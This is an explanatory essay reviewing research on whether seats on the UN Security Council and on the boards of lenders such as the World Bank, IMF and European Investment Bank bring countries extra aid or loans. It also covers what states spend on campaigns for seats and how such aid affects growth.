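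Even the disloyal group usually voted with the United States. In the slightly smaller sample that Foncillas and colleagues use, elected members disagreed with the United States at least once in 183 of 344 country-years, but still voted with it 88 percent of the time in those years. One dissenting vote might still matter to a president who wants unanimous support. Dreher and colleagues also find that votes on important resolutions, such as those that attracted the most attention online, account for the link with money. This fits vote-buying better than the earlier IMF study's finding that news coverage made no difference.

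Yemen's experience fits the pattern. After the 1990 vote on Iraq, it lost US aid and received no IMF programme for six years, although it badly needed one.

### How members would have voted without the money

A link between votes and money does not show that the money changed any votes, because nobody can observe how a paid member would have voted without the money. Suppose the United States arranges $20 million each for ten members that vote with it, and eight of them would have done so anyway. The records would look the same if the money had won all ten votes. But the $200 million changed only two votes, so each changed vote took $100 million rather than $20 million.

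There may also have been no bargain. A new government that is friendlier to the United States and keener on economic reform may both vote with the United States more often and find it easier to agree a programme with the IMF. Assigning seats by rotation does not solve this problem, because members still choose how to vote.

Dreher and colleagues address this problem in two ways. First, they control for how often each country voted with the United States in the General Assembly the year before. The estimates hardly change for the two lenders, and the premium in US aid falls from 42 to 33 percent. So a country's general closeness to the United States explains little of the result, although the previous year's votes would not reflect a change of government since then.

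The second check uses two lenders over which the United States has less influence. The United States is not a member of the Islamic Development Bank and has much less power at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development than at the World Bank. Council members that voted with the United States received no more than usual from either. If these countries had simply become better borrowers, we might expect every lender to lend them more. The test is helpful but limited, because both banks serve fewer countries than the World Bank, which makes a modest effect harder to detect.

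*Buying Votes and International Organizations* (Dreher, Lang and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study, also looked at the other permanent members. It found similar results for France and the United Kingdom but not for China or Russia. However, France and the United Kingdom rarely vote against the United States, so their results may largely reflect the same votes.

These checks make a link between loyalty and money more plausible, but they don't show which votes the money changed. Dreher and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they "cannot rule out omitted variable bias, especially regarding voting behavior".

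The extra money seems to depend on how a member votes, so an exchange rate between a seat and cash based on it would be closer to a price for agreement than a price for influence. A government that wants a seat to pursue its own views might lose most of the extra money by doing so. Members disagreed with the United States in more than half of the country-years, which suggests that many of them valued an independent vote more than what they expected to lose. But we do not know what anyone had offered them, so we cannot infer a price from their choices either.

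### Aid for friends and loans for others

The United States seems to reward friendly members with its own aid and less friendly ones through the lenders. Vreeland and his co-authors call the second practice "dirty work" because the lender does what a government would rather not be seen doing.

They attribute this to domestic politics. Extra aid to an old ally attracts little attention, but the president's opponents can easily attack extra aid to a country that often opposes the United States. The State Department reports to Congress every year on how each country votes in the General Assembly, and some of these reports list US aid alongside the votes. A 1983 law restricted aid to countries that consistently opposed the United States. Congress removed the restriction in 1990 but has since threatened to bring it back. Few voters follow what happens inside the IMF or the World Bank, and a president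 can say that the lender made the decision. The borrower may also prefer a loan from one of these lenders if its public would object to a deal with Washington.

To test this, Dreher and colleagues measured friendship before a country's time on the Council, most simply by whether it had received any US aid two to five years earlier. Countries that had received aid got more of it when they voted loyally on the Council, but no significant increase in loans. For countries that had received none, loyal votes brought no extra aid, but IMF lending rose by more than 200 percent and World Bank lending by more than 150 percent. These large figures probably rest on a few dozen cases at most, because only about one country-year in five had no US aid, and few of those belonged to loyal Council members.

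A second measure uses each country's record of voting with the United States in the General Assembly over the same earlier period. It covers the whole sample and has a correlation of 0.7 with the share of Americans who view the country favourably. The pattern is the same, but the effects are smaller. IMF lending increases by about 100 percent for the countries whose votes differ most from those of the United States, and the increase disappears for US allies.

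The "less friendly" group is large and extends well beyond hostile states. When Foncillas and colleagues repeated the analysis for the World Bank, they found a significant increase for states that had voted with the United States less than 45 percent of the time, which made up roughly two-thirds of the sample.

In one of the study's examples, Bangladesh was on the Council in December 1979 and supported a resolution calling on Iran to release its American hostages. US aid to Bangladesh fell that year, while IMF commitments rose from nothing to $85 million, and then to $400 million in 1980. World Bank lending rose from $156 million in 1978 to $417 million in 1980.

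In two other cases, World Bank lending rose before the country joined the Council. Lending to Ecuador rose from $45 million to $213 million in 1990, the year before it joined, and fell to $173 million in its first year as a member. Lending to Guinea rose by $145 million in 2001, the year it won its election. Shareholders may have paid both countries in advance, or the loans may have been unrelated to the Council.

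Tanzania shows that the same case can be used to support different arguments. It entered its first IMF programme in 1975, the year it first joined the Council. *Global Horse Trading* treats this as a sign of favouritism, pointing out that the loan's conditions were notably weak, though the IMF said the loan was a response to the oil crisis. *Bilateral or Multilateral?* instead presents Tanzania as a friendly country that the United States rewarded directly, and whose IMF loan was only about $10 million.

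Japan may have its own reasons for paying through a lender. Foncillas and colleagues note that its imperial past makes open pressure on other countries awkward, so it tends to use its influence quietly at the Asian Development Bank, where it is the dominant member. Dreher and colleagues cite a 2013 study of Japan by Daniel Lim and James Vreeland as evidence that regional development banks also favour countries that matter to powerful states. Payment through a bank could explain why Kuziemko and Werker found no increase in Japan's own aid.

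### When Congress blocks the direct route

Foncillas and colleagues argue that presidents use a lender only partly to hide a deal from voters. A president needs Congress to fund aid, but can press the World Bank for a loan without asking Congress. They therefore split the years 1961 to 2015 by whether the president's party controlled both chambers. The table shows the extra money that went to members who always voted with the United States.

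| | President's party controls both chambers | Opposition controls at least one |
|---|---|---|
| US aid | +62% | +3% |
| World Bank loans | +6% | +67% |

Of the four increases, only the two large ones are statistically significant. The extra World Bank money went to countries that were not close to the United States. Foncillas and colleagues suggest that allies already borrow so much from the bank that a further increase would be too obvious. An ally that votes loyally while the opposition controls Congress may therefore receive nothing extra by either route.

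This division also helps with the problem of unpaid votes. A borrower has no say in who controls Congress, and becoming friendlier or more creditworthy would not explain why a country received aid in some years and loans in others. The researchers also found that, between 1946 and 2024, the Council's elected members cast about ten more votes against the United States in a year when the opposition controlled at least one chamber than in other years. Friendly members were among those that opposed it more often.

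If friendly members go unpaid in those years, their votes are the best available evidence of how paid members behave when payments stop. The difference remains after controls for the president's party, the Cold War and the number of votes held. It could still have other causes, since a president who faces a hostile Congress may also pursue different policies at the UN.

The evidence covers only one period in which Republicans controlled the presidency and both chambers, from 2003 to 2006, with nine country-years of loyal membership. It also leaves out the IMF, because too few Council members were at high risk of a financial crisis to allow a fair comparison. *Global Horse Trading* looked for the same pattern in IMF programmes. Members got more programmes when the opposition controlled part of Congress, but the result did not hold after adding control variables.

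Republicans have again held the presidency and both chambers of Congress since January 2025. *Divided Government and Multilateral Assistance* (2026), a July blog post by the same researchers on Duck of Minerva, asks whether Democratic gains in the midterm elections would push the Trump administration back towards multilateral lenders. The researchers expect partisan loyalty to make presidents less concerned about hiding unpopular deals, and an opposition Congress to be more likely to block aid. Past behaviour suggests the administration would then turn to the World Bank and the IMF, but it has been unusually hostile to them and may not want their help.

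## Seats on the boards that approve loans

Borrowers with a seat on the World Bank's board receive more than twice as much from the IBRD as other borrowers, but no detectable extra money from IDA. The World Bank says the same directors usually serve on the boards of both arms, so the difference probably comes from how each arm divides its money or which countries borrow from it. Directors of the European Investment Bank also bring loans to the regions where they work. The evidence on the IMF is thin and contradictory. The more careful of two studies finds that a board seat brings more loan conditions but not larger loans.

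### An extra $60 million from the IBRD

Kaja and Werker (2010), in *Corporate Governance at the World Bank and the Dilemma of Global Governance*, found that developing countries on the board receive an average of $60 million more in IBRD loans than countries that are not on it, which more than doubles their funding. If both figures come from the same comparison, the usual amount must be below $60 million a year. The extra lending is large for a typical borrower, but even if doubled to allow for inflation since the study's data, it would be about a quarter of one percent of what the IBRD committed in its latest fiscal year.

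Kaja and Werker also found that the bonus is larger when many governments want IBRD loans, and that it rises most for countries whose seats carry the most influence. We would expect this if directors steer money, because a director's support can move a project up the queue when governments want more than the bank can lend, but adds little when the bank can fund every sound project. However, demand for loans tends to be high during financial crises, and a country in financial trouble might have borrowed heavily even without a seat on the board.

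Kaja and Werker think informal rules and norms in the boardroom explain the bonus better than the power of the vote. In an earlier version of their study, *Corporate Misgovernance at the World Bank*, they also attributed it to boardroom culture. This explanation fits a board that rarely holds formal votes. Two serving directors, writing in The Japan Times (2024), described their work as "building global consensus on a day-to-day basis". In a group like that, a director who objects to a colleague's loan can expect objections to the next loan for their own country, so directors have a reason to let each other's home projects through. Staff who want to avoid objections at the meeting also have a reason to find out beforehand what each director wants.

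Votes may still matter indirectly. The most influential seats bring larger gains, but if courtesy among colleagues were the whole explanation, a director with 4 percent of the votes should win no more for their home country than one with 2 percent. This suggests that some directors get more courtesy than others, perhaps because of their votes, their experience or their country's standing.

A seat can also raise a country's borrowing in some years without raising the total. Suppose a country was due to receive a $60 million loan in the year after its term, and its director gets the loan to the board a year early. Annual figures would show an extra $60 million during the term, although the country only got the same loan a year sooner. A dip in lending after the term would reveal this. This is realistic, since the bank has sped up loans to governments friendly to the United States.

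### Which borrowers get a seat

Few constituencies rotate their seat among all members. In many, the largest member keeps it or a few countries take turns, and the bank may want to lend to those countries anyway. Zheng (2023), in *The Bargaining Power of Borrower Countries and the World Bank's Conditionality*, argues that large, creditworthy borrowers have bargaining power apart from their votes because they take big loans and repay them reliably. The bank charges richer borrowers higher interest than poorer ones and passes part of the IBRD's income to IDA. Lending to safe borrowers also protects the bank's triple-A credit rating, which lets it borrow cheaply. Retained earnings, which come largely from borrowers' interest payments, make up about 70 percent of the IBRD's equity.

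Zheng examined the bank's policy loans from 2005 to 2021 and found that these borrowers tend to get less stringent conditions. A country such as Brazil or Mexico might therefore hold a seat because it is the largest member of its group, and borrow on good terms because the bank values its business. Country fixed effects would not control for this advantage if a country became more creditworthy at about the time it joined the board.

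*Small State Influence at the IMF Executive Board* (Luongo 2025) describes three more ways the selection of directors could bias estimates of a seat's value. Governments that are good at international politics may win both seats and loans. A government that expects a crisis may try harder to get a seat. Powerful states may press a constituency to choose a country that will cooperate with them, then reward that country for other reasons. Each would make a seat look more valuable than it is, so the $60 million estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

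The missing bonus at IDA counts against some of these explanations. If board members did better only because their governments were well connected, we might expect them to do better at both arms. But the countries that borrow from the IBRD are mostly richer than those that borrow from IDA, and probably have more influence whether or not they sit on the board. That could partly explain the difference between the two arms.

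### How IDA's formula removed the advantage

Kaja and Werker suggested two reasons why a seat might bring no extra money from IDA. Directors may hesitate to push their own country's claims on a fund for the world's poorest people, and IDA uses a formula to set how much each country can receive.

IDA's history supports the second reason. Before 1989, countries on its board received more new commitments than other eligible countries. After that, the advantage disappeared. This pattern holds with country fixed effects and a range of other controls. A study that pools both periods could therefore find no clear average effect even if board members received more in the earlier one.

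The main change in IDA's own procedures was the growing weight of staff ratings. World Bank staff score each country's policies and institutions, and these scores have come to drive most of IDA's lending. In the version of the formula that took effect in July 2017, a country's allocation is proportional to:

rating³ × population × (income per head)^−0.125

The rating runs from 1 to 6. It combines the staff's scores for a country's policies and institutions with a score for how well its existing projects are going, which counts for less. Governance gets about two-thirds of the weight. IDA also gives each country a base amount that does not depend on the rating. In this invented example, two countries have the same population and income and differ only in their rating.

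| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Rating cubed | 27.0 | 46.7 |
| Population | 20 million | 20 million |
| Income per head | $800 | $800 |
| Allocation, excluding the base amount | $100 million | $173 million |

B's rating is 20 percent higher than A's, and its allocation is 73 percent higher. Poverty has much less influence than the rating, since halving A's income per head would raise its allocation by only 9 percent.

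Suppose country A joins the board and its director wants 10 percent more money for it. Persuading the other directors will not help much, because the formula has already set the amount. The director would have to get the staff to raise A's rating from 3.0 to about 3.1. There is no sign that directors manage this, since countries on the board have not had higher ratings than others, either during the Cold War or afterwards.

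Since the late 1980s, the donors that fund IDA have increasingly intervened in how staff rate countries, pressing for the ratings to cover their own concerns, such as the environment, gender, the role of the private sector and military spending. A government that helps choose these criteria can affect every country's allocation for years, but the benefit would not appear as extra money during its term on the board.

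The Cold War was also ending when the formula changed around 1989, and the United States and its allies had less reason to reward poor countries for their loyalty. Morrison (2011), in *As the World Bank Turns*, studied IDA's allocations from 1977 to 2005 and found that they followed US aid during the Cold War but not afterwards. If friendly governments also tended to sit on the board, the end of the Cold War could have removed board members' advantage even if the formula had not changed.

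Comparing IBRD lending before and after 1989 would help to show whether the end of the Cold War or the ratings formula better explains what happened at IDA. The Cold War ended for both arms of the World Bank, but only IDA relied increasingly on ratings. If the IBRD bonus survived, the formula would be the better explanation. The average Kaja and Werker report for the IBRD does not show whether it did.

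The advantage of a board seat at IDA also may not have shrunk. It was statistically significant in one period and insignificant in the next, but the second estimate may just be less precise. The ratings also left IDA some discretion. IDA has long capped its lending to some countries with very large populations. Morrison also found that in the last two decades of the data IDA lent more to countries that owed money to the IBRD, apparently to help protect the IBRD from missed repayments.

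### Directors' home regions at the European Investment Bank

The European Investment Bank (EIB) belongs to the member states of the European Union and lends mostly within the Union. Every member state always has a director on the board, so researchers cannot compare countries with and without a seat. *The Political Economy of Multilateral Lending to European Regions* (Asatryan and Havlik, 2019) instead compares regions within countries.

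Most directors of the European Investment Bank are senior officials, for example in finance ministries, who keep their main jobs and travel to Luxembourg several times a year to decide on loans. Asatryan and Havlik collected career data on 470 directors and alternates who served between 1959 and 2015. They counted a region as represented while a director who worked there was on the board, and matched these dates to the bank's direct loans, which are for projects costing at least €25 million. They compared each region with itself over time and with other regions of the same country in the same year, so a national recession or a decision to lend more to the whole country cannot produce the result.

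A represented region is about 17 percentage points more likely to receive at least one loan in a given year. That increase is about two-fifths of the sample average of 42 percent. Other versions of the analysis give increases of 15 to 21 points.

Among regions that receive a loan, those with a director do not receive more money in total, but this estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 41 percent less to 60 percent more. Combining the chance of a loan with the amount, Asatryan and Havlik estimate that having a director raises lending as a share of the region's economy by 0.98 log points. They describe this as a 98 percent increase, but in the kind of model they use, it is an increase of about 167 percent. The combined estimates leave out some of the fixed effects, so the 17-point estimate is more reliable.

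The timing suggests that the director raises the chance of a loan. That chance rises when the director joins, stays high throughout the term and falls almost at once when the director leaves. It does not rise significantly before the appointment. It also does not fall significantly below its usual level afterwards, as it would if directors had only brought forward loans that were coming anyway.

The effect appears both among regions that contain a capital city and among those that don't. This matters because 435 of the 470 directors come from capital regions, and a capital may attract both officials and large investments. The effect also remains after the researchers account for money from the EU's regional funds, which often pay for the same projects as EIB loans.

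Extra loans to a director's region are not necessarily a waste, because a director who knows the region may be better at telling which projects will succeed and could save the bank the cost of finding out. Asatryan and Havlik looked for several signs of such knowledge.

| What they examined | Expected if directors use local knowledge | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Time the director had worked in the region | More loans after longer experience | No such link |
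| Spread of loan sizes | A wider spread, as good projects get more and weak ones less | No wider spread |
| Type of project | Smaller, more complicated projects that outsiders find hard to judge | Only very large infrastructure projects |
| Regions that directors moved to later | No extra loans before the move | Weak signs of extra loans near the end of the term |

The last row is the most suggestive, because a director is unlikely to have special knowledge of a region before working there but may want to please a future employer. The EIB seems aware of such conflicts, since its code of conduct bars former directors from lobbying the bank for a client or employer for six months after they leave.

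Loans also go to the regions where directors work, but not to those where they studied. If directors acted out of affection for places they had lived, both should gain, so this suggests that directors benefit professionally or personally.

Favouritism therefore looks more likely than local knowledge, but Asatryan and Havlik do not claim to have proved it. They had no data on how well the loans performed, which would be the most direct test. If the extra loans failed more often than others, that would suggest favouritism rather than good judgement. Regional authorities might also apply for more loans once they have a contact on the board. In that case the region would still have received the money because of the seat, but the director need not have favoured anyone.

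Even if the director does favour the region, the benefit may go to the director's employer or city, and the national government may gain nothing it would have paid for. The same problem arises at the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank arm that invests in private companies. Its board represents both the countries where projects take place and the home countries of the companies that run them. Luongo cites research that found benefits from a seat there, but a company could receive those benefits without its government receiving any extra money.

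### Seats on the IMF's board

There is no good direct evidence that a seat on the IMF's board brings a country larger loans or easier terms. The Security Council results do not provide such evidence, because the Council members that received IMF loans may not have sat on the IMF's board.

*Does being an IMF executive board member (Re)pay?* (Malan, 2018) comes closest to finding larger loans. Using data on 99 countries from 1984 to 2014, it estimates that a board position raises the amount a country borrows by about 0.5 points and the amount it repays by about 0.2 points. The abstract does not define these points, so they cannot be converted into money. The study also includes countries that competed for their seats or held them permanently, and Luongo argues that its controls cannot rule out the three kinds of bias described above.

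To avoid these biases, Luongo studied only the two African constituencies that shared the continent's seats from 1980 to 2019. Their members take turns in an order set in advance, so a government that foresees a crisis cannot easily get a seat early. Luongo counted a country as having a seat if one of its nationals was either the director or the alternate, a deputy who usually becomes director later.

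In a draft paper from January 2025, a board seat raises a country's chance of entering an IMF programme in a given year by an estimated 2 percentage points. The confidence interval runs from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 8, so the estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero, though a modest effect remains possible. The estimated increase is about 11 points for members of the French-speaking constituency, which is significant only at the 10 percent level, and there is no increase for the English-speaking one. Among the 237 programmes in the sample, those of board members were no larger than others. The estimated effect on programme size is slightly below zero, with a standard error about five times as large.

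With all the controls included, a programme that began while a country had a seat contained more than twice as many conditions as one that began while it had no seat. In Luongo's revised draft from August 2025, which counts years without a programme as having no conditions, a seat adds about four conditions a year. This increase could also arise if a seat led countries to enter programmes more often, and the revised draft reports some signs that it does. But the result is similar when Luongo looks only at years with a programme.

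The extra conditions may be a penalty that powerful shareholders use to discipline a director's country. Luongo argues instead that the borrowing government wants many of them. A finance minister who already plans to freeze public wages can blame the IMF for the freeze, and a condition on fighting corruption may make the programme more popular.

To support this reading, the January draft reports that leaders whose countries entered a programme while on the board were more popular and did better in elections than leaders who entered one without a seat. The August draft compares types of condition instead of relying on those tests. It finds significant increases in conditions on labour (such as limits on wages and public employment), poverty, the environment and institutions, but not in conditions on debt, privatisation, trade and investment, which the United States and its allies tend to favour.

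This comparison is weaker than it appears. The estimated increases in US-favoured conditions and in labour conditions are about the same size, roughly a quarter of a standard deviation each. The estimate for US-favoured conditions is less precise and so not statistically significant, but the results do not show that the two increases differ. The results are consistent with a government that shapes its own programme, but they do not rule out one that has to accept whatever its creditors demand.

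The evidence that directors try to influence their own country's loans is better. When an African borrower had a seat on the board, an executive director took part in 10 of 19 negotiations, compared with 34 of 196 when it did not. African directors also speak for nearly twice as long when the board discusses their own country. Directors from five leading shareholders do not speak longer in those discussions, so longer meetings alone do not explain the difference. Edwin Mtei, a Tanzanian who served on the board, wrote in his memoirs that he could give his full attention to the role only after his own country's programme had been agreed.

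The board approves almost every programme that reaches it, so a director who wants to change one has to act earlier. Luongo thinks that powerful states tolerate this early influence because an unhappy director could embarrass them. In one recent case, about half of the board reportedly worried that a large loan to Argentina owed more to the Trump administration's liking for the country's president than to sound policy, and journalists found out. Powerful states may prefer to let a small country shape its own loan than have its director spread such complaints.

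Rotation only approximates a random experiment. IMF employees told Luongo that they had no reason to think anyone had manipulated the order, but could not rule it out. Countries with fast growth and weak state institutions were somewhat more likely to get a seat, and Luongo controls for both. The analysis covers only the IMF's ordinary loans, not the cheap loans that many of the poorest African countries rely on, so it cannot show whether a seat helps with those.

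A country can also use its seat for purposes other than borrowing. Arias, Clark and Paddon Rhoads (2025), in *Power By Proxy*, analysed 52,551 internal IMF documents from 1987 to 2017. They found that states advance their preferences more effectively when they represent other countries as well as themselves, even if they are otherwise weak. A government might value this influence more than any loan or hardly at all, and lending records don't measure that value.

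### When a seat brings money

A seat seems to bring money when the people on the board, or the staff who want their goodwill, can choose who receives it. The IBRD and the EIB consider loans one at a time, and countries or regions with a director receive more. Countries on IDA's board also received more until ratings began to determine its allocations. At the IMF, where rules limit the size of loans but leave more room to negotiate their terms, a seat is associated with different terms but not with more money.

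This rule is only a reasonable expectation, because it rests on a few lenders that differ in much more than their discretion. If it is right, the extra money depends on rules that the seat's holder does not control. A country that joined a constituency in the 1980s hoping for more from IDA could have waited ten years for its turn and found the advantage gone, although the seat and its votes had not changed.

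None of the estimates above comes from a climate fund or a technical agency, so applying the rule to such bodies means extrapolating. The board of the Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in developing countries, approves proposals individually, so a seat there could plausibly work like one at the IBRD. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is less like the bodies studied, because its main work is inspecting nuclear facilities and setting safety standards. It also runs technical projects in its member countries, and a seat on its board might help a government obtain one. But governments may want the seat mainly for a say in how the agency responds to suspected violations, in which case a study of project money would miss most of the seat's value.

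## What states spend on a seat and who gains from the extra money

Rich countries compete for elected seats on the Security Council even though winning brings them no aid. Donors that give more aid are more likely to win, but on average they don't raise their aid budgets for the campaign. Developing countries that get extra aid for holding a seat may gain less from it than the sums suggest, because aid committed during a term seems to do less for economic growth than other aid. Their governments can still benefit from the money even if their populations don't.

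### What candidates offer for votes

How much a candidate must offer for votes in the General Assembly depends largely on whether it has a rival. African states usually avoid contests by rotating seats, but any member of the Western group can run, and some declare years ahead to deter rivals. Switzerland, for example, announced in 2011 that it wanted a seat for 2023–24.

Reinsberg (2019), in *Do Countries Use Foreign Aid to Buy Geopolitical Influence?*, searched two decades of news reports for candidates' offers. Fifteen reports mentioned pledges of aid, and twelve mentioned closer economic ties. The real numbers are probably higher, since newspapers would not report private promises.

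The offers included money, investment and diplomatic support. New Zealand paid almost $1 million to the Commonwealth's secretariat in 2011–12 and gave Commonwealth countries more than $4 million in technical assistance while seeking support for its bid. Japan promised that its companies would invest $5.7 billion in infrastructure in Bangladesh, which backed Japan's candidacy. Australia supported Rwanda's application to join the Commonwealth, and Rwanda supported Australia's bid in return.

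These offers are hard to add up. New Zealand's payments were a direct cost, but Japanese companies presumably expected to earn a return in Bangladesh, and supporting Rwanda cost Australia almost nothing. A foreign ministry's campaign budget for travel and receptions would include none of these offers.

The 2008 contest between Turkey, Austria and Iceland for two Western seats on the UN Security Council shows how openly governments can bargain. Uzonyi (2025), in *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council*, describes how Turkey rapidly increased its aid from 2003, when its campaign began. Icelandic officials later told researchers that several governments had listed what Turkey had given them and asked whether Iceland could match it. Iceland's banks had just failed, and many ambassadors doubted that the country could give more in future. Turkey won 151 of the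 192 votes on the first ballot. But Icelandic officials have a reason to blame their loss on Turkey's money. Turkey may also have won votes by holding meetings around the world and trying to end its old rivalries with Greece and Armenia.

### How much aid helps a candidate

Uzonyi also tested the link between aid and election statistically, using data from 1960 to 2022. The analysis estimates a country's chance of winning a seat in a given year from the aid it gave the year before, its income, population and level of democracy, and the time since it last served. Donors that gave more aid were more likely to win, but sending more peacekeepers made no significant difference.

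Most of the countries in the sample are rich donors, with a typical income of about $25,000 per head. The sample therefore helps explain which donors win seats, but not whether a donor has an advantage over a poor country, which would usually compete in another regional group.

The estimated effect is also small. A donor in the sample had on average a 5.4 percent chance of winning a seat in a given year. The main estimate implies that a donor with that chance would raise it to about 6.3 percent by doubling its aid, and to about 9 percent by giving ten times as much. A government that wanted only a seat would have little reason to double its aid budget.

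Even this small effect may not be due to the aid. A government that wants a larger role in the world may give more aid, open more embassies and also run for the Council more often. The main analysis cannot separate the effect of aid from the effect of running more often, because it treats a country that did not run in the same way as one that ran and lost. A further test of only the contested elections, which Uzonyi puts at about a quarter of the total, found that candidates that had given more aid to their own regional group were more likely to win. Aid to the group had no significant effect in uncontested elections, as we would expect if candidates need to call in favours only when they have a rival.

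Uzonyi repeated his analysis with a model designed for rare events, but this check adds no support. The published table shows identical coefficients and margins of error for both models. Two such different models would almost never produce identical results, so the table probably contains a mistake.

Reinsberg asked instead whether donors increase their aid while they are campaigning. He followed up to 35 donors from 1995 to 2016 and counted a donor as campaigning in any year when the news mentioned its bid. On average, aid grew no faster in those years. This was true of direct aid, general contributions to international organisations, and earmarked aid, which passes through an international organisation for a purpose the donor chooses.

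Earmarked aid did grow faster during the campaigns of donors with weaker governance and of those most engaged in international affairs. Reinsberg suggests that voters in a country with a corrupt government trust an international organisation more than their own officials to spend aid well. He also expected newer donors to rely on earmarked aid, because their own agencies cannot expand quickly, but the estimate for them is not statistically significant.

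The study's dollar figures for these increases are unreliable. Reinsberg took the logarithm of the size of each yearly change in aid and added a minus sign when aid fell. A rise of $1 million therefore counts as 13.8 and a fall of $1 million as −13.8, while a rise of $100 million counts as only 18.4. The results mostly reflect whether aid rose or fell rather than by how much.

The two studies are compatible if governments vote for countries that have been generous for years and give little weight to a sudden increase in aid. Uzonyi gets a similar result when he uses a donor's average aid over three years. If governments do vote this way, a successful candidate would have given most of its aid anyway, so that aid is not a cost of the seat. The prospect of a seat could still stop a government from cutting aid. When the cost of receiving refugees put pressure on Sweden's aid budget, its foreign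 ministry warned that large cuts would force Sweden to give up its candidacy.

### What campaign spending reveals about a seat's value

A rich state expects no aid in return for winning a seat, so its campaign spending is useful evidence of what it will pay for other benefits, such as prestige, a say on matters that affect it or the chance to promote a cause. Canada, for example, said it would use a seat to promote "human security".

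Suppose a government spends $20 million on a campaign for a seat, expecting to raise its chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent. That 20-point increase must be worth at least $20 million to it, so the seat must be worth at least $100 million. If half of the $20 million was aid it would have given anyway, the campaign cost only $10 million and the minimum falls to $50 million.

Nobody outside the government knows how much of the aid was extra or how much the government expected it to improve the country's chances of winning the seat. Spending also depends on competition. A country without a rival may spend almost nothing on a seat it values highly, while a country in a close race may spend a lot on a seat it values only slightly more than the cost. In either case, the calculation gives a minimum that could be far below the seat's true value.

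A government's campaign spending also shows only what a seat is worth to that government at that time. While Kevin Rudd's government was campaigning for Australia's seat, the opposition leader Tony Abbott promised to abandon the bid and cut aid if he won the election. A rich government's spending also doesn't show what a poor one would pay, because $20 million, a minor expense for Australia, would be a large one for a small, poor country.

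Rich states may also use aid to keep a seat on a lender's board. Switzerland sits on the boards of the IMF and the World Bank, where it leads a constituency that includes Poland and several Central Asian countries. It does not have enough votes to hold the seats alone, so it has a reason to keep those countries content, and aid is one way to do so. But Switzerland might also give them aid for other reasons, so comparing its aid before and after a country joined the group would be more informative than the amount that country receives now.

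We cannot subtract these costs from the seat premium, because the countries that bear them are mostly not the ones that receive the premium. A European donor may spend a lot to win a seat and receive no aid, while an African country whose turn has come may receive the premium without an expensive campaign. For many developing countries, what happens to the money after it arrives matters more than what they spent to win the seat.

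### Growth and democracy after a term

In *The Pernicious Consequences of UN Security Council Membership* (2010), Bueno de Mesquita and Smith make the strongest claim that a seat harms its holder. They found that, compared with similar countries not on the Council, elected members' economies grew more slowly, their governments became less democratic and their press became less free. In an earlier draft, *Selling Out on the UN Security Council* (2009), they estimated that members' economies shrink by 3.5 percent relative to comparable countries over the two-year term and the two years after it.

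For a country with a $10 billion economy, a 3.5 percent loss would be $350 million, far more than Kuziemko and Werker's average premium of $16 million a year. If both figures are right, the country would be much better off without the seat.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith blame the aid itself. A leader with money from abroad can pay a small group of supporters and depends less on taxes from a healthy economy. The leader may then neglect growth and find it easier to silence opponents. They report worse damage in autocracies, where leaders can misuse aid more easily.

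Omar Bashir and Darren Lim disputed this explanation in 2013. They found that members grew more slowly even after accounting for how much aid they received, so the aid could not be the cause. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith replied that loans and other "easy money" can have the same effect as aid. That is possible, and members do receive more loans, but the broader claim is harder to test because no dataset records every favour a member receives.

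It is also doubtful that the seat causes members' slower growth. Dreher, Eichenauer and Gehring (2014), in *Geopolitics, Aid and Growth*, repeated the analysis without high-income countries and allowed for the similarity of a country's growth from one period to the next, and the difference between members and other countries was no longer statistically significant. In their data, most of the gap also existed before members joined. Members' income per head grew by 1.25 percent a year in the four-year period before membership and 1.06 percent during it, compared with 1.80 percent in countries that never served.

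The new analysis covered only growth, so it does not affect the findings on democracy and press freedom. Those findings are harder to explain by the premium, since a few million dollars a year seems too little to change how a country is governed. A leader whose vote matters to powerful states may also face less criticism from them, which could weaken democracy even without extra money.

### Whether aid to members does less for growth

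Dreher and colleagues then asked a narrower question. They did not ask whether a seat slows growth, but whether aid promised during a term does less for growth than aid promised at other times. Their main regression is:

ΔGrowth_it = α + β·ΔAid_i,t−1 + γ·ΔAid²_i,t−1 + δ·UNSC_i,t−2 + ζ·(ΔAid_i,t−1 × UNSC_i,t−2) + η·ΔX_it + ε_it

Each *t* is a four-year period, and Δ is the change from the previous period. Aid is the amount all donors paid out as a percentage of GDP, and UNSC is the share of the period that the country spent on the Council. X contains the other influences on growth. The key coefficient, ζ, is negative if aid promised during a Council term does less for growth.

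The periods differ because aid takes time to work. If a country serves in 2001 and 2002, donors promise extra aid in 2001–04 and pay most of it in 2005–08. The regression then tests for its effect on growth in 2009–12.

Among countries whose aid rises by 1 percent of GDP, yearly growth is 0.61 percentage points lower in those that served for two years than in those that did not serve. Over four years this difference would come to more than 2 percent of GDP, which is so large that the direction of the result is more believable than its size.

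Dreher and colleagues ran the test with three growth models that other researchers had used. The table shows whether aid promised during a term did less for growth than other aid. Two asterisks mark significance at the 5 percent level, and three mark significance at the 1 percent level.

| Growth model | All countries | Africa only |
|---|---|---|
| Burnside and Dollar | Less effective*** | Less effective** |
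| Rajan and Subramanian | Less effective** | No significant difference |
| Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, with country fixed effects | No significant difference | Less effective*** |

The African results matter most because seats there rotate. Aid is less effective in two of the three models, and the third has a smaller sample and uses five-year periods, which fit the expected timing less well. The published version, *Geopolitics, Aid, and Growth* (2018), reaches the same conclusion for all countries and for Africa.

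The result depends on the timing. When the researchers tried other gaps between membership, payment and growth, almost none of the estimates were significant. That fits their account of how slowly aid works, but a real effect would probably also appear in neighbouring periods, since donors don't pay all aid on the same schedule.

Aid can be less effective without being harmful. In the first model, more aid clearly reduced growth only in countries that had served for two years and whose aid had risen by more than 3 percent of GDP. The average US premium is far too small to cause such a rise in most countries.

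But a seat could leave the population worse off even if every dollar of aid did some good. Suppose a country normally receives $100 million in aid, which adds $20 million to national income. A seat raises its aid to $130 million, but donors stop checking how the government spends it, which makes all of the aid a third less effective. The aid then adds only about $17 million to national income, so the country gains less than before even though its government has $30 million more to spend.

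### Why the money might achieve less

Donors that want a government's vote have less reason to insist on a good project or to stop paying when it breaks its promises. Dreher and colleagues cite research by Christopher Kilby, who found that the World Bank spends less time preparing projects for politically important borrowers and that this makes the projects worse.

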